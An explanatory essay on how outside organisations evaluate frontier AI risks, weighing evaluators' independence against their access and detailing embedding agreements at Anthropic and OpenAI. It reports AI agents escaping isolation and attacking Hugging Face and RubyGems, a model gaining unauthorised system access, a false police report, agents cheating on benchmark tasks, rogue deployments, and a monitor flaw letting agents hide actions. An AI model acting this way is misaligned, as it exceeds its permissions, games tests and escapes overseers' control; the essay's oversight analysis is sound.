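# Independence and access in third-party evaluation of AI risks

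## Who evaluates frontier AI from outside, and what independence and access mean

In third-party evaluation of AI, an organisation separate from the developer assesses a model's risks or the developer's safety practices. The field has developed around frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people who run it, and whether the company's precautions would hold if it did.

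The people who know most about these risks work for the companies that build the models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the frontier labs, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast it is moving. He was commenting on an assessment by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic had invited METR's staff, which allowed them to see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. Outsiders usually need a company's permission to get such information, and the company can set terms or refuse next time. An evaluator therefore needs enough access to learn something and enough independence for other people to believe the result.

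### The evaluators and their work

Until autumn 2026, third-party AI evaluation was a small, little-noticed field made up mostly of nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests for biological misuse. Transluce has reported on how models behave around mental health, and it also looks for gaps in developers' own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers want.

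Commercial firms do some of the same work. Irregular runs cybersecurity evaluations, Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and the consulting firm Accenture took on an evaluation role at Anthropic in September 2026.

Governments evaluate frontier AI through their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Government institutes cannot necessarily require companies to cooperate. In June 2026 a US executive order asked companies to give federal testers access up to 30 days before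 a release, but the companies may refuse. Neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a test took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Evaluation covers four kinds of work. The most familiar is testing a model directly. Evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose and gives its evidence. They investigate incidents as well. In August 2026, for example, METR published an inquiry into OpenAI agents that had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Finally, evaluators audit practices, such as how a company monitors the models it uses internally.

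Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of work by these evaluators that people often confuse. One is generating facts, for instance by measuring what a model can do. The other is analysing evidence produced by someone else, usually the company. METR does both. Its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was analysis, while its tests of dangerous capabilities generate facts. The two kinds of work require different skills and rely on the company to different degrees. A tester can get a result without trusting anything the developer has written, but a reviewer depends on the developer's evidence being complete and may have no way to find out what is missing.

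The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, says third-party evaluation serves to confirm a developer's evaluations, check their robustness by independent methods, and supplement the developer's own capacity. A developer could want all of these even if the results were never made public. But a public deciding whether to believe the developer also needs an evaluator that can publish its disagreements.

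### Four parts of independence

Independence is freedom from dependence on the party under evaluation, and the dependence can be financial, organisational, personal or editorial.

Financial dependence is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many evaluators are small enough that one client's fees could keep them in business. METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the frontier ones. But it accepts large amounts of free model use. METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. Accenture has a plainer conflict of interest because it also has a business relationship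 with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to corporate customers.

An evaluator is organisationally dependent on a company that owns, governs or controls it. An in-house safety team is the extreme case, because the people it assesses can reassign or dismiss its members. It is harder to tell whether a shareholding creates dependence. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models at OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a sharp critique of the field, but acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

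Personal dependence comes from an individual evaluator's ties to a company, such as having worked there, having a spouse who owns its shares, or hoping to get a job there. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in 2026 was in talks with the company about a job.

Editorial dependence is about who decides what an evaluation concludes and what the public can read. At Anthropic, evaluators on the lowest of three tiers need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

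An evaluator can have one kind of independence without another, so readers learn little from a claim that an evaluator is "independent" unless it specifies which kind. For example, a charity that takes no company money is financially independent, but if it has signed a broad non-disclosure agreement, the agreement limits what it can publish.

### A scale of access

Black-box access is the most limited kind. The evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer does. Developers can expand this access without revealing the model's internals. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of one model, including one without its biological safeguards, so SecureBio could measure the model's capabilities and what the safeguards blocked separately.

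A further form of access is to chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Customers often see only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it. An evaluator who can read it may learn why an agent took a step. METR's Hugging Face inquiry covered the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour.

White-box access is access to a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes for a given input). Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI, which includes analysing models during training runs, needs this access. Hurel and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for full access to weights, architecture, training data and development documents, and call a limited view of the internals "grey-box".

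The highest level is employee-level access, where an embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the same access as its staff. Six METR researchers began working at Anthropic on such terms in October 2026. This differs in kind from deeper access to the model because it lets evaluators learn from the company's logs, documents and employees. Someone with only a copy of the weights cannot tell how the company uses the model internally, which warnings its monitors have raised, or what the engineers say about those warnings.

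Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit outside evaluators' access. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure among the dangers of letting outsiders in, and these dangers generally grow with the depth of access. But a company with something to hide would also refuse access and would probably cite security too, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal reflects a real security concern.

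### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a voluntary standard of about 19 pages on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, is the closest thing the field has to a common rulebook. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

AEF-1's main condition for independence is that the "system provider", the company whose model is under test, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes, and answer a checklist. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. On access, independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1. Transparency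 comes largely from the checklist, which shows readers the conditions under which the evaluator worked.

An evaluation can go ahead even when it falls short of the standard. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days, sixteen short of the standard. It disclosed all of this in its AEF-1 statement, which led to NPR's reporting and let readers judge how far to rely on the result.

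Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has many gaps. Its employment question covers only simultaneous work, so it misses a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract and a pending offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also does not expressly bar control by a competitor, though a competitor's equity stake would need disclosing. The METR evaluator's job talks illustrate the first gap, since the team could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own published disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have left the talks out. These gaps look easy to close with better drafting. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle now.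 That problem is much harder to fix through drafting, because it arises whenever a company is free to withdraw access.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. Its more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also want evaluators to have access to the same systems, data and physical spaces as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments. Companies could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

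### Why a credible finding needs both

A hypothetical case shows how independence and access interact. A company runs thousands of AI agents on its own servers and has built a monitor to catch any that break the rules. The public wants to know whether the monitor is faulty and, with no information about it, puts the chance at 50 per cent.

An outside tester with no ties to the company can use the model only as a customer does. If the monitor is faulty, the tester has a 5 per cent chance of coming across a sign of it, and otherwise honestly reports finding no problem. If the monitor is sound, the tester always reports finding no problem. By Bayes' rule, a reader who put the chance of a fault at 50 per cent before seeing a report of no problem should then lower it to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49 per cent.

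Now suppose a tester works inside the company, reads the monitor's logs and is certain to notice any fault. The contract lets the company block publication, and the company allows only one in ten findings of a fault to be published. In the other nine cases, the public gets a bland statement that it can't tell apart from a clean result. If the public began by putting the chance of a fault at 50 per cent, it should put it at 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent, after reading such a statement. It has learned almost nothing, even though the tester knows whether there is a fault.

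If a tester has the logs and the right to publish, and misses one fault in ten, the same reassuring report lowers the chance of a fault to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9 per cent. A reassuring report is useful only if the evaluator would probably have found a fault and been able to report it. If testers never report faults that don't exist, a published fault is conclusive whoever found it, so even an evaluator with limited access or limited freedom to publish can be valuable when it does find and report one.

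### From informal pilots to embedding pledges

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years there as a researcher. She told TIME she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She had also been one of the company's more openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside. That year she founded ARC Evals, at first on her own, within the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

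METR was the first well-known outside evaluator of frontier AI, and many people took its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits. In 2024 METR clarified that they had been informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to letting those findings affect a release. METR's access was also inadequate. OpenAI wrote in its published account of GPT-4 that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was more capable in relevant ways. OpenAI said a reliable judgement would require both.

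Outside evaluators were in a better position by 2026. In May METR published a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in August it worked with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face inquiry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September President Trump presented a voluntary accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

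Contracts followed within weeks of the September pledges. METR's researchers moved into Anthropic in October, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The pledges had left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report. Without a law, the companies have largely set the terms of access themselves.

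## The case for evaluators who stay outside the company

An evaluator that wants nothing from a company does not have to accept its terms. Anyone can buy access to a released model, test it and publish the results. If the company dislikes the results, it has no invitation to withdraw and no confidentiality agreement to invoke. Others can test the same model to check the results. There are also far more outsiders than a company could employ or invite, and some may find flaws that its own testers missed.

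Without outside evaluators, the public has to rely on companies' evaluations of themselves. At an October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, described a practice where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's summary of the event, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

### Why in-house evaluation is not enough

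Shayne Longpre's 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, gives the fullest version of the argument about numbers. Longpre, then a PhD student at MIT, had worked with experts from universities, security, the AI industry and civil society. He praised the companies' testing teams but thought they had too much to cover. By his group's estimate, about a billion people were using these systems in dozens of languages, and a company probably doesn't have a fluent tester for every language. Some flaws also take a doctor or a lawyer to recognise.

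Longpre distinguishes first, second and third parties. First parties are the company's own testers, who have the deepest access. His examples of second parties are the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's red-teaming network, outside experts whom OpenAI recruits to attack its models. Third parties can be anyone else, including users, journalists and "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws so that they can be fixed. Third parties have the most independence and usually the least access. By this definition, the METR researchers working at Anthropic look more like second parties, although people in the field usually call METR a third-party evaluator. Longpre thinks all three groups are necessary and that third parties get the least support.

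The benefit of adding testers depends on the flaw. Suppose each tester has a one in a thousand chance of noticing it. A team of ten then has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.999^10), while a thousand people working separately have a 63 per cent chance. But ten insiders who can read the company's logs might each have a 10 per cent chance, which gives them a combined 65 per cent chance, slightly better than the thousand outsiders. If the flaw is visible only in the logs, outsiders without access to them won't find it, however many there are.

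Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, pays people to try to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a public contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, and only 2.8 per cent of attempts worked, but that still came to 157,308 successes. This is good evidence that large numbers of people can find rare failures, but weaker evidence that insiders had missed them, because the developers may already have known about many of the weaknesses.

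### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Outside evaluators are not quite as free as the argument suggests, because they still need an account. Testing a model's safeguards can involve asking it for things the company's usage policy forbids, and the company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, as long as the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close the researchers' accounts. Most importantly, the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Otherwise a company could promise to protect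 good-faith research and then decide that an embarrassing study did not qualify.

Someone who finds a conventional security vulnerability in a major program can usually count on legal protection, a platform for reporting it and perhaps a reward. Google alone paid out $12 million in rewards in a year, according to Longpre. In April 2025 he said that people who found other kinds of AI flaws had almost none of these things, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started some bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). People who found such flaws tended to keep quiet, email one company or post about them on social media.

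Longpre proposes a standard report form and a system that sends each report to everyone who needs it. Sending reports widely matters because a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) may work on models from several companies. An evaluator bound by one company's confidentiality terms might not be free to warn the others.

People who do this work made similar complaints at the 2024 workshop. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data or steal parts of a commercial model, and said it was often unclear whom to tell about such flaws. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council wanted the law to protect research on bias and harmful outputs as well as security testing. But he said that examples of research abandoned out of fear would be very helpful in making the case, which suggests that advocates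 did not yet have many. It is hard to say how much research the legal risk has prevented.

### The worry about unearned credibility

Some sceptics think embedded evaluation could do harm. A company can get good publicity by announcing that respected evaluators are coming, before they have found anything. If the company's terms then keep them from seeing or publishing the most important evidence, the public may trust the company more without learning anything about its safety. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Bak-Coleman goes further and argues that funding and personal ties have already compromised the evaluators.

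Early news about the terms gave the sceptics some support. On 13 October 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with the information they gathered, weeks after the companies joined a voluntary programme to give such evaluators access. The Turkish technology site Tamindir relayed the report in *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026).

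OpenAI's agreements followed in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed them and thought OpenAI had chosen its evaluators well. But he said the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access, because evaluators would get only some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. Apollo Research also agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

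The same agreement has terms that weaken the sceptical argument. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If it refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A careful reader can then give the report less weight. The worry about unearned credibility applies more to people who hear only that Apollo has been inside OpenAI and found no serious problem.

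### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. His letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), grants them real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He also admits that for years he mistakenly played down colleagues' warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. The letter is partly a recruitment appeal for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and others like it.

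Bengio was writing to employees, so only some of his reasoning applies to embedded evaluators. Evaluators don't build the next model, and METR's staff don't get their salaries from Anthropic. But their work could still help a company release a model if it reassures customers or regulators. They might also fall into the motivated reasoning Bengio describes, because someone who has worked hard to get inside a company has a motive to believe that being there does some good.

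Bengio has called for independent third parties to scrutinise companies' safety methods, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. In October 2026, he joined 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. In their letter, they also called for independent oversight and said that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. He would probably worry less about evaluators working inside a company than about their needing its permission to be there.

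Joe Benton had already done much of what Bengio asked by leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He wanted to work "from the outside" to keep the public informed. Yet in October METR sent six researchers into Anthropic. If Bengio's advice applied to everyone who works inside a frontier company, it would count against part of METR's work.

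### Evaluations from outside

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in early December 2026, is a large example of what outsiders can do with released models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the work. Of the 20 models Gray Swan ran through 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

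Other people cannot repeat these tests exactly, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data. But they can build their own tests, as the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had done in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reported that on the center's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent chance of cheating and Grok 78 per cent. Every other model scored at least 39 per cent. The two benchmarks use different tasks and partly different models. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok on both, but overall cheating rates differed widely between them, so the rough order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

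Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has industry ties, having developed 12 other safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. It still reported that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The model's failure rate was 94.3 per cent.

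The cheating benchmark measures how released models behave in Gray Swan's scenarios, but it can't show how often agents cheat while working inside their developers' own systems, or what in their training led them to cheat. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

Outsiders can measure what models can do as well as how they behave. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index gives agents the kinds of jobs advertised on freelancing sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. According to IT Brew, the best agents went from successfully completing 2.5 per cent of the jobs to doing passable work on around a fifth in about a year. These jobs were where the researchers first noticed agents taking shortcuts, such as using an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

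Evaluators can judge a finished job without access to company secrets. But they can't learn from results on freelance work how much a frontier company's researchers gain from unreleased models, which is among the things the public most needs to know about the pace of AI development.

### What outsiders cannot see

The main objection to staying outside is that frontier companies have models they have not released and run agents on their own systems, where customers never see them. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports Benton's warning that a company could lose control of its AI, or go through an "intelligence explosion" of very rapid progress, without the public ever knowing. In a TIME article with Charlotte Stix, Bengio (2025) also warned of serious risks from the models that companies use internally.

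Even AI companies can be slow to notice what their own models have done. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts, which outsiders could not have searched without its help.

Outsiders can reply that some serious incidents leave evidence on other people's computers. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, an online software repository, in May. The agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to obtain users' credentials. People outside OpenAI can examine evidence like that without the company's cooperation.

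But someone has to recognise what the evidence shows. In another incident, an Anthropic model sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police during a test. Anthropic noticed two months later and told the police, according to Tamindir. If a model quietly sabotages research at the company that built it, there may be nothing for outsiders to find.

A better reply is that companies should have to disclose more. Benton wants them to report their safety incidents and near-misses, along with their progress towards AI that can improve itself. With that information, outsiders could investigate much more without joining a company's staff or accepting its terms. But they would still have to trust that the disclosures were complete. Benton also wants independent assessors to confirm that companies meet minimum safety standards, and the assessors would probably have to go inside the companies to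 check some of those standards.

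## The case for evaluators who work inside the company

A frontier model can cause harm before its developer releases it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release was therefore inadequate for managing AI risk. By the time of such a test, the company may already be using the model internally, and it has made most of the training choices that shaped the model's behaviour.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provided some evidence for this argument. METR judged that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without their developer's permission. The agents could not yet have made a rogue deployment that would withstand strong security and monitoring, but METR expected them to get substantially better at this within months. METR needed more non-public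 information to reach these conclusions than companies had given evaluators before.

Working inside also lets evaluators test a company's monitoring software. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Employees also know things that nobody has written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A colleague may tell an inside evaluator about an important document that an outside reviewer would not know to request.

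### Amodei's essay and its endorsements

Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Amodei conceded in it that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this line as the essay's most important admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

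An Anthropic co-founder proposed embedded evaluators and promised them permanent, employee-level access in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reproduced. They would verify that Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment during training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was doing what it claimed.

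Embedding was the first step of a three-step plan. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Embedding came first because a company that slows down falls behind if its rivals only pretend to, so an agreement between them is worth little unless someone can check it. Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better once permanent embedded evaluators made them verifiable. If he is right, the evaluators would serve competing companies as well as the public.

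Other executives responded within hours. Sam Altman called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised OpenAI would do the same, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). He didn't define "employee-like". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidential paperwork to go public, which gave them a commercial reason to look well supervised.

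### From the pledge to a contract

The pledges went far beyond what evaluators' contracts had allowed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required testers to get written approval to publish anything and treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. In June 2026, METR's post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model still needed approval from the company's communications and legal staff, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

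Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

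Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

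### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

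Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (how the neural network is built) from the six evaluators. It worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains. The six work apart from the rest of METR, perhaps for the same reason. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

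Anthropic says that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can affect safety. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would weaken any monitor that relies on reading that reasoning. METR would then be relying on Anthropic to recognise that the stakes were high enough to justify sharing the details.

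METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers can't check METR's opinion of a redaction, but they can learn that something was removed.

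These terms belong to the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information, can publish without approval, and can publicly challenge redactions. The highest tier adds access similar to an employee's.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Probation is a reasonable precaution with an unfamiliar partner, but it adds to the incentive to be gentle that Bak-Coleman described, and Anthropic can block the early reports.

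METR had published its own proposed terms the day before, on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms come closest to METR's proposals on redactions, which METR can discuss openly.

Private interviews need more than general encouragement to share information, because an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision if the manager will hear about it. The proposal to have company staff watch evaluators at work would have made candid conversation very difficult. Even without a veto over publication, a company that takes months over its redactions can delay a finding until it has replaced the model concerned.

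In October, METR also described what evaluators need for experiments on unreleased models. Ideally, they would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic promised access equal to that of its risk-assessment teams. Whether that is enough for METR's experiments depends on what those teams can use.

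### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedding on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, work for organisations that stood to gain access, though all signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five minimum conditions, and Anthropic's terms meet some better than others.

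The letter's conditions for independence cover editorial control and payment. They also rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with it. METR does well on these conditions, except that it accepts free model use. SecureBio lacks full editorial control as long as it needs permission to publish, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic would probably disqualify it.

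Companies should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees. Anthropic has engaged biosecurity specialists and was in early talks with Hugging Face. But only METR has employee-level access, so no other evaluator is in a good position to notice what its team overlooks.

**Transparency.** Anthropic's redaction categories mostly fit the letter's short list of permitted reasons, except for legal privilege. That exception could matter a lot after a serious incident, when lawyers may direct the company's investigation and much of what employees write for them may be privileged. The letter also calls for a time limit on redactions and for prompt, unfiltered communication between evaluators and the company's board. CNA's account of Anthropic's terms includes neither.

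**Protection from retaliation.** This condition covers retaliatory lawsuits as well as loss of funding. METR's funding looks fairly secure, since METR says donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its access is less secure. Amodei called the access permanent, but he also said Anthropic was making the commitment unilaterally, and a company can usually reverse a unilateral commitment.

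Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as its risk-assessment teams is very close to what the letter calls for, though the letter adds candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The letter exempts only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, so Anthropic's exclusions for architecture and privileged information go further than the letter allows.

Most of the gaps would matter little while Anthropic and METR got on well, but they would matter after a damaging finding, when METR might need a deadline, a hearing with the board or protection against losing its access.

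### What OpenAI promised and delivered

OpenAI had tried a form of embedding before Altman promised it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and issued them devices that never left the premises.

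The two researchers had enough access to find serious vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public had to trust OpenAI's account of them.

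On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. According to ITPro, OpenAI said their access would include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Mowshowitz described the individual projects, including METR's on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for successful behaviour.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
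| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; an eight-week follow-up intended for early 2027 |
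| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

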